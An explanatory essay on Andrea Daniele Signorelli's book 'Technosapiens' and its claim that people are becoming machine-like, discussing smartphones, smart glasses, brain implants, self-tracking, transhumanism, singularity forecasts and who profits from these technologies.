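# Andrea Daniele Signorelli's "Technosapiens": the argument that people are becoming like machines

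## What is "Technosapiens", and who wrote it?

*Technosapiens. Come l'essere umano si trasforma in macchina* is a book by the Italian journalist Andrea Daniele Signorelli about digital technology and the people who use it. D Editore, based in Ladispoli, near Rome, published it in 2021. Signorelli argues that people are becoming more like machines, more than artificial intelligence (AI) is becoming more human. The design magazine Domus, to which he contributes, translates the subtitle on its page about him as "how the human being turns into a machine".

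Barnes & Noble sells *Technosapiens* as an e-book for $7.99, and its page for the book carries the publisher's description. The publisher begins by saying that human beings are the ones changing, and dismisses talk of AIs growing ever more human ("altro che"). Digital technologies, from smartphones to augmented-reality headsets and brain-computer interfaces, are merging with the body, the publisher writes, and creating the conditions for a humanity that is more efficient, more rational, faster and more measurable. The publisher then asks who really gains from this and what is given up in return.

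This summary is based only on the opening lines of that description, not on any chapter of the book. Those lines give the thesis and the two questions but not Signorelli's evidence or answers, and a sales text is a poor basis for guessing at either. Signorelli did discuss the premise in an interview with Basili (2026), *Andrea Daniele Signorelli*, on the Italian news site Giornalettismo. He said that, despite all the problems along the way, the movement so far has always been towards a closer integration of the human body and technology.

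Of the four adjectives, "efficient", "fast" and "measurable" could describe a processor, while "rational" is an old compliment for a person. A company could use all four to advertise a smartwatch, so the description's criticism comes entirely from its questions about what people gain and what they give up in return.

The contrast between humanised machines and mechanised people wasn't new in 2021 either. In a 2007 Italian article, *Dall'Homo sapiens sapiens all'Homo technologicus*, De Toni and Battistella described two very different entities converging, with the machine becoming human and the human becoming "machinised". They also cited a 2004 forecast that computers would one day "speak our language" and that people would begin to feel "naked" without their wearable computers. De Toni and Battistella treat the two changes as parts of one process. The publisher of *Technosapiens* dismisses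 the idea that machines are becoming human and keeps only the idea that people are becoming like machines. This makes a sharper slogan but a claim that is harder to defend, since both changes can happen at once.

### The author

Signorelli was born in 1982 and began writing about technology around 2014. As a young journalist he worked in an online newsroom where people talked about search rankings and how to get the most out of social media. He told Basili that this got him thinking about how much algorithms were shaping the quality and distribution of news. Most Italian technology journalists at the time reviewed products, he recalled, and very few took a more theoretical view.

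Since then he has focused on the relationship between new technologies, politics and society. He has written for La Stampa, Wired, Domani, la Repubblica and the online magazine Il Tascabile, among others. The International Journalism Festival's *Andrea Daniele Signorelli* page, from its 2025 edition, also credits him with "Crash", a podcast on making sense of the digital world.

Signorelli has also written sympathetically about technology. His report on Informatici Senza Frontiere, an Italian non-profit organisation of computer specialists, appeared in Gervasi's collection *D come digitale*, which accompanied a festival in Rovereto. The organisation's volunteers have supplied free hospital-management software to African hospitals and to the largest hospital in Kabul, so that staff can see, for example, when vital medicines are about to run out. They also work on applications that let blind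 people read a newspaper and on devices that help musicians keep playing after losing the use of their hands. In the same report, Signorelli warns that AI systems tend to reflect the outlook of the men, nearly always white, who program them.

### The books around it

*Technosapiens* is easy to confuse with Signorelli's earlier book *Rivoluzione artificiale*, whose subtitle means "man in the age of intelligent machines". Informant published *Rivoluzione artificiale* in June 2017, and Ledizioni reissued it in print and as an e-book in April 2019.

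"Technosapiens" has four parts. The first explains how AI works, from spam filters to machine learning, and ends with the prospect of superintelligence and the technical obstacles to it. The second covers ethics, and the third covers dangers to people, including biased algorithms, automated policing and autonomous weapons. The last is about the future of work. It discusses mass unemployment, a universal basic income, and two political utopias that welcome automation (accelerationism and "fully automated luxury communism").

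The part on ethics is the most interesting to compare with the 2021 thesis. Its headings cover the consciousness of AIs, human rights for robots, their right to life and procreation, freedom from slavery, and the right to speak and vote. These are all questions about machines that come to resemble people, an idea that the publisher of *Technosapiens* dismisses in its opening words.

That change of mind is smaller than it seems. On the first page of the 2017 book, Signorelli takes up the question the mathematician Alan Turing posed in 1950, whether machines can think. He answers that they cannot, and that they process enough data to find connections in it. A few pages later he adds that a program that learns to spot cats in photographs still does not know what a cat is. So he already doubted that AI was becoming human. The description of *Technosapiens* adds that the people who use AI are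 becoming more like machines.

In his 2017 book, Signorelli also asked who profits from a story about technology, a question similar to "who really gains?" in the 2021 description. His example was the Perceptron, an early learning machine that the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built in the 1950s. In 1958, the New York Times presented it as an electronic brain that would teach itself, become conscious and perhaps one day explore other planets. The prototype weighed five tonnes, filled a room, and could tell right from left. The US Navy was paying for the work, and Signorelli suspects that Rosenblatt inflated his promises to secure the money.

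It returns in the title of his next book, *Simulacri digitali* (ADD Editore, 2025), whose subtitle, as Barnes & Noble lists it, refers to "the hallucinations and deceptions of new technologies". According to the publisher's description, marketing, storytelling and finance are used to sell an illusory future for political and economic ends. Another book, *Storia umana dell'intelligenza artificiale*, was due from Laterza in October 2026. Basili introduced it as a departure for Signorelli, a history of AI from the 1940s onwards rather than a critical pamphlet.

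### Four terms from the debate

The publisher of *Technosapiens* refers to the "utopias" of brain-computer interfaces. The word alludes to people who hope for such a future, and their debate has its own vocabulary.

**Transhumanism** is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence. Gli Stati Generali's *Transhumanism* (2025) traces it to the old question of whether human beings can overcome the limits of their condition, above all death. Rosso (2022), in *Il funambolo e le sue macerie*, described the hope as an age when humanity throws off the "chains" of poverty, old age and death. Rosso was reviewing Van Mensvoort's *NextNature* (2022), also published by D Editore, and grouped it with other recent non-fiction about what might come after the human being. *Technosapiens*, which D Editore published a year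 earlier, fits in the same group.

One example of the transhumanist hope is mind uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer so that it can outlast the body. Fasoli (2021), in *Tecnologie di smaterializzazione*, a doctoral thesis at the Catholic University in Milan, treats it as the last stage of a progression that starts with the cyborg, a being part organism and part machine. Transhumanists welcome a faster and more rational humanity. A critic may agree with them that people are merging with their devices, but dispute whether this is a liberation, and for whom.

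**Human enhancement** is the use of technology to raise a healthy person's abilities, rather than to treat illness or disability. The same device can serve either purpose. In May 2025 MIT Technology Review Italia reported on a patient who writes with a brain implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's company. That use is treatment, but giving the same implant to a healthy person who wants to work a computer without a mouse would be enhancement. In the interview *Musk vuole impiantare un chip negli esseri umani*, in the magazine MOW, the neuroscientist Giorgio Vallortigara said that Neuralink's aims seem to extend beyond medical problems to that kind of use.

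The distinction between treatment and enhancement matters when judging what people give up for technology. A patient weighs the risks of an implant against the loss of an ability, whereas a healthy buyer weighs them against keeping healthy hands. The devices for injured musicians in Signorelli's Rovereto report are treatments. "More efficient" and "faster" describe enhancement, so the real good that technology does for disabled people does not by itself answer the worry in the description.

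**The singularity** is a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. The standard example is *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in which the American inventor Ray Kurzweil set the date at 2045. The prediction has an openly religious side. In a dialogue from the book, reproduced in Paginauno's *Dialettica del transumanesimo*, Kurzweil tells Bill Gates that "we need a new religion", because the old ones served largely to rationalise death when nobody could do much about it. Gates thinks the new religion will need a messiah, but Kurzweil considers messiahs part of the old model. They agree that an advanced computer might serve as a prophet.

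Signorelli calls this style of thinking "digital millenarianism", after the religious movements that expected the end of the world. His objection, as he told Basili, is that AI is a tool that people have built gradually since the 1940s, laboratory by laboratory. That is a fair point about where AI came from, but gradual progress so far does not rule out a singularity. The objection does show that Signorelli's claim about people becoming like machines does not depend on Kurzweil's forecast, since people can come to live by a machine's standards even if no machine is smarter than a human.

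**Technological determinism** is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society has to adapt to it. The Spanish neuroscientist Rafael Yuste gives a clear example in an El País interview, reprinted in Italian in Il Blog di Beppe Grillo's *Il futuro della neurotecnologia*. He says that people will become hybrids, connected to the network through their heads instead of through a phone, and that he does not have "the slightest doubt" it will happen. Signorelli came close to the same position in 2017, when he said it was vain to hope to stop or even slow the "robotic revolution".

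De Toni and Battistella's *Dal sapiens sapiens all'homo technologicus* starts from a different idea of cause and effect, in which people make technology, technology affects them in turn, and the two evolve together. On this view, devices can change people, but the outcome isn't fixed in advance because people still choose what to build next.

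## How does the book say people become like machines?

The publisher of *Technosapiens* describes three stages: smartphones in the present, augmented-reality headsets in the near future, and brain-computer interfaces in "utopia". Each stage brings the technology closer to the body, from the pocket to the front of the eyes to the inside of the skull. The publisher doesn't say which of these devices is supposed to make people more efficient, more rational, faster or more measurable, or how.

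Signorelli's journalism from the time explains some of the book's reasoning. *Classe 2030* (Signorelli, 2020), an article for Wired Italia published a year before the book, described how school might look in ten years. It quoted *Re-engineering Humanity*, a book by two Americans, the law professor Brett Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger. Before their book came out, Quartz's *Instead of asking, “are robots becoming more human?” we need to ask* reported that the two had been asking for years whether humans were becoming more like robots. The publisher's description of *Technosapiens* opens with nearly the same line.

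In their favourite illustration, Facebook friends flooded Frischmann's inbox with birthday wishes, and he was annoyed enough to change the date on his profile to a random day in midsummer. Six months later the wishes flooded in again. In *Reversing Turing*, a 2020 essay with Selinger, Frischmann writes that most of these friends didn't know when his birthday was and were responding automatically to a prompt. The two believe that digital technologies train people "to act like predictable machines".

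This gives "like a machine" a fairly exact meaning: a person responds to a prompt with a greeting that the prompt's designer can predict. The publisher's meaning is slightly different, since its four adjectives do not include "predictable", and someone who sends congratulations on the wrong day is acting quickly but hardly rationally.

### Smartphones

A smartphone's sensors register movement and location, and its apps can record what the owner reads, taps and buys. The apps also send the owner information, such as directions, prices and notifications. As an example, Signorelli told Basili in 2026 that he reads Google Maps reviews in the metro on his way to a shop. Searching on the way makes a shopper faster and more efficient, and arguably more rational, since he knows more before he chooses.

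It is less clear that people become more efficient over the whole day. Smartphone use had reached five hours a day by 2022, according to La Civiltà Cattolica's *Contro lo smartphone*, a review of a book by the computer engineer Juan Carlos De Martin. Someone who saves ten minutes on the way to a shop and then scrolls through videos all evening has not become more efficient. The five-hour figure also does not show that anyone is turning into a machine, because it includes novels, phone calls and chess as well as prompts and replies.

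In his article about schools, Signorelli asked whether more screen time would make it harder for young people to read books. He suggested that the question might be badly put, because reading can adapt too. He described Betwyll, an Italian app on which pupils read a story and comment on it together. Six novellas by Pirandello drew more than 10,000 comments, and a teaching consultant told him that the app allowed deep reading in an environment where people are usually easily distracted.

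The same app also makes readers measurable. It can show which passages pupils discussed, which ones bored them and where each child got stuck. Teachers used to pick this up by watching the class. Signorelli took the idea of collecting such data in a "student profile" from the AI investor Kai-Fu Lee. The profile would record each child's strengths and weaknesses, and algorithms could use it to tailor lessons. Most parents would welcome that, at least while the profile stays with the teacher.

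### Augmented-reality headsets

An augmented-reality headset uses cameras and motion sensors to track the position of the wearer's head. A computer works out where a digital object should appear, and a transparent display adds it to the view. The wearer no longer has to take anything out of a pocket. Signorelli told Basili that having to pull out his phone is, for now, the remaining gap between online and offline life.

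Glasses could make people faster for that reason alone. The claim that they could also make people "more rational" depends on the software. The eyewear trade fair MIDO, relaying Meta's arguments for the technology, lists AI that can perceive the world and "proactively anticipate" the wearer's needs. Such an assistant might well steer people towards better decisions, but the reasoning would take place in the software. A wearer who accepts every suggestion would resemble Frischmann's Facebook friends more than a rational agent.

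In January 2020 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of what is now Meta, predicted that "breakthrough" augmented-reality glasses would arrive during the decade. Domus' *Smart glasses introduce to a world of real and virtual architectures* (2020) discussed this forecast alongside the Light, a chunky pair of mixed-reality glasses from the Chinese company Nreal that needed a cable to a smartphone. So when *Technosapiens* came out a year later, the industry also expected such glasses in the "near future".

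Smart glasses have since found buyers. EssilorLuxottica, which makes Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses with Meta, said it sold more than seven million pairs in 2025. Il Sole 24 Ore judges that they no longer appeal only to enthusiasts and could become a real alternative to ordinary glasses, earphones and action cameras. Most pairs sold in 2025 had a camera, microphones, speakers and an AI assistant, but no display. Wearers can ask about a building but can't see anything drawn over it, so these glasses are not augmented reality.

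Meta came closer in September 2025 with the Ray-Ban Display, which went on sale in the United States for $799. The wearer can read messages or follow a map on a small screen in one lens. A wristband detects the electrical signals of the forearm muscles, so a slight finger movement works as a click. The wristband goes back to 2019, when Facebook bought the start-up Ctrl-Labs for about a billion dollars. Blitz Quotidiano reported then that Facebook wanted a bracelet to control devices "as a natural extension of movement", and that the bracelet would probably be an intermediate step towards control by thought.

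The bracelet blurs the line between the publisher's three stages, because it gives people who have only bought glasses a little of the brain-computer interface. The timetable has held up less well. Manufacturers ship more than a billion smartphones a year, and Il Sole 24 Ore reports that Zuckerberg himself expects the move from phones to glasses to take at least a decade. In September 2026, five years after the book, Signorelli was still saying that smart glasses would "probably" be in front of our eyes soon.

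### Brain-computer interfaces

In January 2024 Neuralink put its first human brain implant into Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down. Electrodes on thin threads pick up the activity of nerve cells in the part of his brain that controls movement. As Arbaugh imagines moving his hand, software learns which patterns of activity go with which intended movement, then converts those patterns into movements of a cursor. Il Post's *Com’è vivere con Neuralink nel cervello* reports that a year and a half later he was still using the implant to control a computer and play chess and video games, although many of the threads had slipped out of the brain tissue in the first weeks. Neuralink made up for much of the loss by changing the software.

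Neuralink counted only 12 people with its implant in September 2025 and 21 in January 2026. Synchron, Paradromics and Precision Neuroscience are developing rival devices. In a January 2025 headline, MIT Technology Review Italia warned readers not to expect a product from Neuralink yet. "Utopia" was a fair description in 2021 and still is for healthy people.

In May 2024, Neuralink reported that Arbaugh, using his implant to move a cursor, could convey 8 bits of information per second. The company's engineers managed about 10 with an ordinary mouse. Arbaugh's speed is a huge improvement for someone who cannot move his hands, but a person with working hands would have undergone brain surgery to become slightly slower. Later versions may overtake the mouse, and enhancement will then become a practical question, but Arbaugh's case cannot settle whether an implant would make a healthy person faster.

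Arbaugh's case also raises a difficulty for the description's central idea, that machines make people machine-like by merging with their bodies. He has merged with a machine more literally than anyone else in this debate, and it lets him decide for himself when to play chess.

Signorelli's article on schools describes one in Hangzhou, China, where facial-recognition software analyses how attentive the children are and reports it in real time to teachers, school heads and parents. Signorelli objects that the children are forced to behave like model pupils because they cannot escape the system, not because of their teacher, their upbringing or their own choice. They are measurable, and presumably efficient, without wearing any device, just as a web page was enough in the case of Frischmann's friends.

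How machine-like a person's life becomes depends less on how close a device is to the body than on who sets the goal and whether the person can ignore the device. Signorelli's article supports this, because his worry about Hangzhou is the compulsion. The three stages are still somewhat useful as a warning, since a device is harder to ignore when it sits in front of the eyes, and harder still when removing it requires surgery.

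### Measuring oneself: the case of Alexandra Carmichael

Compulsion can also come from within, and the clearest example is self-tracking, the regular measurement of one's own body and behaviour. Tirabeni (2022) begins its history with the pedometers of the mid-twentieth century, which counted steps and so let people set themselves a target. Smart bracelets and watches do the same with far more data, which their sensors collect almost automatically and transmit in real time. In April 2015, the month the Apple Watch went on sale, Fondazione Bassetti's *The Self At Your Wrist* (2015) described its wearers as on the threshold of "a new quantified existence".

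A tracker estimates how many calories its wearer has burned from their step count, weight, height, age and sex. According to Doppiozero, this reflects an "arithmetic" idea of well-being, moral as well as physical, in which calories eaten and calories burned should balance. People now use the devices to judge their everyday conduct, not just a run. *Quantifying the Body* (Boldi and Rapp, 2022) explains that enthusiasts in the "quantified self" movement seek "self-knowledge through numbers" and believe that precise measurement is the starting point for becoming an "optimal self".

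Alexandra Carmichael belonged to that movement. She had co-founded CureTogether, a website where patients compared treatments, and for a year and a half she took 40 measurements a day, including her weight, diet and exercise. In 2010 she stopped, and explained why in a post on the movement's website. Her self-worth had come to depend on the data, so she felt fat when she gained a pound and lazy when she missed a run. She had stopped trusting her own sense of how she was, and wanted to trust it again.

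Carmichael's account is independent of *Technosapiens*, but it shows better than any headset what "more measurable" could mean for a person. She did all of it by choice, and the numbers were her own and, as far as anyone knows, accurate. The harm came when she began to judge herself by them, as an engineer judges a machine by whether its readings fall within the permitted range.

She also chose to stop tracking herself. A machine could not have made that choice, and the children in Hangzhou can't stop either. We can't tell from one case how often self-tracking goes wrong. Plenty of people count their steps for a month, walk a bit more and then stop wearing the bracelet.

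### Who gains?

Basili asked whether people had felt a need for the metaverse, Meta's project for a virtual world entered through a headset. Signorelli answered that the need was Zuckerberg's. Zuckerberg wanted an endless supply of data to turn into money. He also wanted to own the hardware and the operating system, which he has never managed to do.

Company accounts support the part about hardware. Apple took in about $210 billion from iPhones in its 2025 financial year. Meta had revenue of about $200 billion in 2025, nearly all from advertising, and reached most of its users through phones that run on Apple's or Google's software. Its division for headsets and glasses lost about $19 billion that year. Meta's shareholders are funding those losses for a chance to own whatever replaces the phone.

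Signorelli's point about data fits Meta, which sells advertisers access to its users, much better than Apple, which earns most of its money by selling devices. Neuralink had no product on the market in June 2025, when investors put $650 million into it. The answer to "Who really gains?" is therefore different for each of the three stages. Phone makers and advertising companies gain at present, while glasses and implants are still speculative investments.

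Users benefit too, as Arbaugh plainly has. The Italian singer-songwriter Eugenio Finardi was at an airport when his phone, using data from his watch, warned him of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. Creatori di Futuro's *I dati biologici una garanzia che non c’è* credits the timely diagnosis with saving him. Signorelli's school article describes pupils at King's Ely, in England, exploring a coral reef in virtual reality during a geography lesson, using a type of viewer that costs a few tens of euros. Their teacher said it was as if they were really there. A company can profit from a watch that also catches a heart condition, though the publisher, by writing "really", invites readers to suspect that the benefits to users are a front for somebody else's profit.

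### What does it cost?

People give up some privacy when devices monitor their bodies. Finardi's rescue depended on a continuous record of his heart, and Creatori di Futuro tells the story to argue that the whole field of medical sensors needs reform. A device that reads brain signals could reveal much more than a watch that measures the pulse. MIT Technology Review Italia reported in October 2024 on a new Californian law that protects consumers' brain data, because technology companies already collect such data and could draw inferences from it. These companies sell headbands and similar gadgets that need no surgery, so healthy customers are already giving up this privacy, well before any implant has reached them.

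The other part is harder to measure. In the passage Signorelli quotes, Frischmann and Selinger fear that adults will forget why it is good to let children make their own decisions, including wrong ones. Not paying attention in class may be an important part of growing up. A school that measures attention every second will record a daydream as a fault, but not what the child might have gained from it.

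Signorelli thought such a system very unlikely in Europe, partly because strict privacy laws protect minors in particular. He presented Hangzhou as a warning about "technological solutionism", the blind faith that new technology can solve every problem. He ended his article by urging schools to use the "ocean of possibilities" without falling for promises that can't be met or that do more harm than good. On that view, pupils in Treviso and Hangzhou could give up very different amounts to the same camera.

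## Does the book treat merging with machines as inevitable?

The publisher of *Technosapiens* writes that digital technologies "are merging" with the human body. The publisher is describing a trend without predicting where it will end, and its use of "utopias" for brain-computer interfaces suggests that the last stage may never come. The limited description on Barnes & Noble's page mentions neither transhumanism nor the singularity. Searches for the book's title found no review in an Italian newspaper or magazine, though one may well exist.

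Signorelli's position is clearer in his other work. He seems to have long thought that the technology will keep coming. He disputes who decides the terms, and he has grown more suspicious of people who announce what the future will be.

### The case for merging

The British mathematician Irving John Good made the main argument for expecting a singularity about sixty years ago, in two articles summarised in Campa's *Il culto della singolarità* (2018). Good reasoned that human intelligence and memory are limited, so nothing in principle prevents a machine from matching or exceeding them. If engineers built a machine that far surpassed every person at every intellectual task, it would also surpass them at designing machines. It could then design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".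 He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

All this could happen without people changing, but Kurzweil expects them to change too. In the introduction to his sequel to *The Singularity Is Near*, which Apogeo publishes in Italian, he lists several trends that are accelerating together. Computing gets cheaper, biologists understand the body better, and engineers work at ever smaller scales. People also tie AI more closely to their own intelligence, until nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) extends the brain directly. The preface, also from Apogeo, defines the singularity as the moment when people merge with machines by connecting their brains to the cloud, expanding their intelligence a millionfold.

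Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gives a reason to want this. Silvestri (2026), in *In che mani siamo*, quotes Altman's 2017 post *The Merge*, in which he guessed that humanity has two options. It can be the "bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed, and fade away as a side branch of evolution. Or it can work out what a successful merger looks like. Anyone who accepts Good's argument has to take Altman's seriously, because if much cleverer machines are coming, people who have only their own brains may be unable to bargain with them.

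A more moderate version of the case doesn't depend on superintelligence. Campa points out that a person can be a transhumanist without believing in the singularity. Someone who would like a better memory, or twenty more healthy years, can argue for them without relying on predictions about 2045. A vaccine already gives a healthy body a new defence, and few people think it makes them less human. Julian Huxley, the English biologist who named transhumanism in 1957, credited Christianity with the idea that everyone can be saved. He wanted to replace that idea with the belief that everyone can reach greater fulfilment.

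Altman's argument doesn't imply that the merger is inevitable either, since he presents it as something people might fail to achieve. Even John von Neumann, the Hungarian mathematician who spoke in the 1950s of an approaching "singularity" in human history, thought people's interests might change and their curiosity about science might die out.

One step in Good's argument, that a machine could design a better machine, can be tested. Researchers could, for example, withhold a recent human-made training method from an AI model and ask the model to invent one as good. Repeated success would support that step. If the model only helped engineers write code faster, progress would still depend on people for ideas.

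In 1999, the robotics engineer Hans Moravec predicted that machines would reach human intelligence by 2040 and pass it by 2050. Kurzweil's date of 2045 falls between the two. Moravec looked forward to this and thought of intelligent robots as humanity's children. He also expected quite a few people to upload their minds into computers, after which nobody would be able to draw a clear line between former humans and conscious machines.

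### A new religion

Campa traces the appeal of the singularity to a long search for a religion compatible with science. He argues that European intellectuals have repeatedly tried to found one since the scientific revolution, and that belief in the singularity is perhaps the boldest attempt so far. The religious tone is deliberate. In 1923 Huxley quoted with approval the idea that the next great task of science was to create a religion for humanity. In Kurzweil's dialogue, Bill Gates asks whether the new religion has a God, and Kurzweil answers "not yet". In his view, God will exist once intelligence has saturated the matter and energy of the universe and the universe wakes up.

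Some people have gone further and founded the Turing Church, which had about a thousand members in 2018, according to Campa. Its members believe that humanity's distant descendants will use technology to raise the dead. Giulio Prisco, one of its leading members, cheerfully admits that this may be our grandparents' religion in different words.

Critics of the singularity could use Campa's history, but he doesn't write as an opponent. He ends with the strongly deterministic remark that if the peoples of the world do not embrace the singularity, the singularity will embrace them. His history also doesn't refute the prediction. Good's argument doesn't rely on religion, and people who hope for something for religious reasons may still be right that it will happen. Signorelli's phrase "digital millenarianism" makes a similar comparison with religion, and it doesn't refute the prediction either.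 There is no evidence that he took the comparison from Campa.

Flavia Marcacci, a philosopher at the Pontifical Lateran University in Rome, discusses Antonio Allegra's book *Visioni transumane* in her essay *Illusioni, certezze, previsioni* (2018). She calls transhumanism weak as philosophy but strong as storytelling. The stories are old. Condorcet, a French philosopher, was already wondering in the eighteenth century whether the human lifespan might keep lengthening without limit. Allegra sees a similar idea in the work of Nick Bostrom, a present-day philosopher who writes that life gets better with each step towards the posthuman. Marcacci complains that such writers borrow the authority of science but skip the slow, disputed process by which scientists arrive at a theory. She agrees with them, however, that technology has changed human life profoundly and will probably continue to do so.

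Her remedy is to label speculation as speculation. She praises the physicist Max Tegmark, who also likes to tell stories about superintelligence but marks which of his chapters describe existing technology and which imagine the far future. The description of *Technosapiens* meets this standard rather well, because it dates each of its three stages, so a reader can tell roughly how much of each to believe.

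### Can machines think?

In *Rivoluzione artificiale* (2017), Signorelli writes that the answer to Turing's question, whether machines can think, is still "no", as it was in 1950. Heos.it's *Macchine calcolatrici e intelligenza* (2025) quotes the passage in which Turing calls the question too meaningless to discuss. Turing then predicts that by the end of the century educated people will speak of thinking machines without expecting to be contradicted, a prediction that Signorelli's answer goes against.

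His reason was that AI systems only relate data to one another. He writes that the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol had no idea what it was doing. This treats two claims as one, the first about whether the machine understands anything and the second about what it can achieve.

The claim about achievement is now out of date. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which the best school-age mathematicians try to prove six difficult results. In 2024, AI systems from Google DeepMind solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal, and a computer program checked their proofs. In 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five, which is gold-medal standard, and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. AI systems have since worked on open research questions.

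Others shared Signorelli's scepticism. As late as June 2025, Paura's *La grande (dis)illusione tra IA e next big thing* quoted the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli, who argues that machine learning never invents new "codes and worlds" and only reproduces the statistical frequencies of past data. Paura found the products of generative AI predictable and rather banal. That may be true of a chatbot's poems, but the Olympiad sets new problems every year, so the proofs were not in the past data.

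Even if these systems were only relating data, that was enough to outdo most of the contestants at the Olympiad, so describing a machine that way is a poor guide to what it can achieve. A gold medal does not show whether a machine knows what a cat is in the way a child does.

Signorelli's first line is also blunter than the pages after it. He goes on to write that software is getting closer to human-style reasoning, and wonders whether it could one day surpass people. He asks whether people should investigate if machines that behave like conscious beings really are conscious, or treat the behaviour as sufficient. He sees a problem with the second option, because people build these machines to work for them, and a machine with rights might not have to.

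Signorelli's short history of AI has aged well. He describes a dispute between researchers who wrote out every rule by hand and a small minority who let programs learn from data. The handwritten rules worked for chess and mathematics but failed at translation, which depends heavily on context. Learning from data has since succeeded in mathematics too, although the programs that check proofs still follow fixed rules. Signorelli has remained cautious about saying that machines think. In his interview with Basili in September 2026, he said that people had gradually put AI together, then corrected himself to say they had at least got it to "simulate".

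### From a "vain hope" to a rigged story

Altman's case for merging looks stronger as machines become more capable. Its first premise could be Signorelli's 2017 remark that it is a vain hope to stop or even slow the "robotic revolution". Signorelli adds that the path "seems irreversible".

He was writing about jobs. Software was beginning to help lawyers search for similar cases and doctors spot skin cancer, and the large American technology companies were investing heavily. Employers had good reason to buy it, because it could do many tasks more precisely and far more cheaply than people. But in the next sentence he denies that people must resign themselves to becoming superfluous. He says they should probably start to imagine a society in which work no longer dominates life, perhaps with the help of a universal basic income. Signorelli's technological determinism in 2017 was therefore limited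 to the machines, which he thought would come whatever anyone did. He thought politics could still decide how people would live with them.

The sociologist Tiziano Bonini suggests testing such sentences by asking who "we" are. In *Harari*, a review of the historian Yuval Noah Harari's *Nexus*, Bonini (2024) asks this about a phrase describing how "we" give algorithms more and more power. He answers that technology companies take this power for themselves, because no policy prevents them. He makes the same point about the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century. He writes that they were fighting the way factory owners used machinery to speed up and replace their labour, not machinery itself. Bonini complains that Harari openly rejects determinism but then implicitly brings it back.

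Signorelli's 2017 sentence fails this test because it describes a revolution advancing with nobody in charge, although he mentions the investors nearby. The description of *Technosapiens* also starts with technologies that merge with the body, apparently by themselves. It then raises the question of who really gains, which introduces people with interests who might have chosen differently. This is only a question, and a publisher may have written it, but Signorelli had said something similar under his own name a year before. In 2020 he thought a classroom like the one in Hangzhou very unlikely in Europe, partly because of European privacy laws. He therefore believed that laws could help keep a technology out of schools, and did not see every technology as unstoppable.

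Judging by the publisher's description of *Simulacri digitali*, Signorelli had come to criticise the idea of inevitability by 2025. The description suggests that stories about technology may now shape the future more than the technology itself does, and that the story is rigged. It also lists "illusions of immortality" among the book's subjects. This is the closest any description of his books comes to a verdict on transhumanism, and the word "illusions" suggests an unfavourable one.

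Other Italian critics were making the same complaint. Nazione Indiana's *Da "Scritture digitali. Dai social media all'IA e all'editing genetico"* (2025) objects that capitalist society imposes technologies as the result of unstoppable progress while describing them as docile instruments. These two descriptions conflict if nobody is free to refuse the technologies.

Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface start-up, shows how believing that something is inevitable can help to bring it about. Altman is one of its founders. According to Silvestri, OpenAI made the largest investment in its first funding round, which raised $250 million and valued the start-up at $850 million. Silvestri asks why Altman keeps building AI if he thinks it might come into conflict with humanity, and suggests the implied answer is that somebody else would build it otherwise. Every competitor can say the same, which gives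 each of them a reason to hurry. Silvestri accepts that Altman and the others may be right about the future, but he is frightened that nobody is in a position to tell them no.

Signorelli has probably changed his mind less than a comparison of the three texts suggests. The 2017 book is about automation at work, the 2021 description is about devices on the body, and the 2025 description is about the stories that sell them. He can consistently believe that companies will automate whatever is cheaper to automate and that they will exaggerate while doing it. His account of the Perceptron shows that he was already suspicious of exaggeration in 2017. Still, his emphasis has shifted. By the time of *Simulacri digitali*, he would surely want to know who benefits when a journalist tells readers that resistance is a vain hope.

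Much of the older view survives in the September 2026 interview. Signorelli cites the metaverse as proof that the public can reject a technology. He calls it almost an act of violence against people's desires and is glad that society rejected it. But he explains the rejection by saying that the metaverse went against a trend. For years people had been blending digital life with physical life, and Zuckerberg suddenly asked them to leave the physical part behind and go to bars and play sports in virtual reality. On this account, people have yet to reject the merger itself, since the one project they turned down departed from it.

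Signorelli doesn't seem to want people to give up their devices. He told Basili that seeing online life as false and offline life as true is wrong and by now out of date. He objects to the way big technology companies push into people's lives and reshape their experiences to suit company interests. A society could in principle change those terms without giving up its phones or glasses.

It is hard to infer a direction from the history of products, because the failures are forgotten and the survivors always appear to follow a trend. Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera and a tiny display, fitted the trend Signorelli describes, but the public disliked it and Google stopped selling it to consumers in 2015. Ten years later, smart glasses were selling in the millions.
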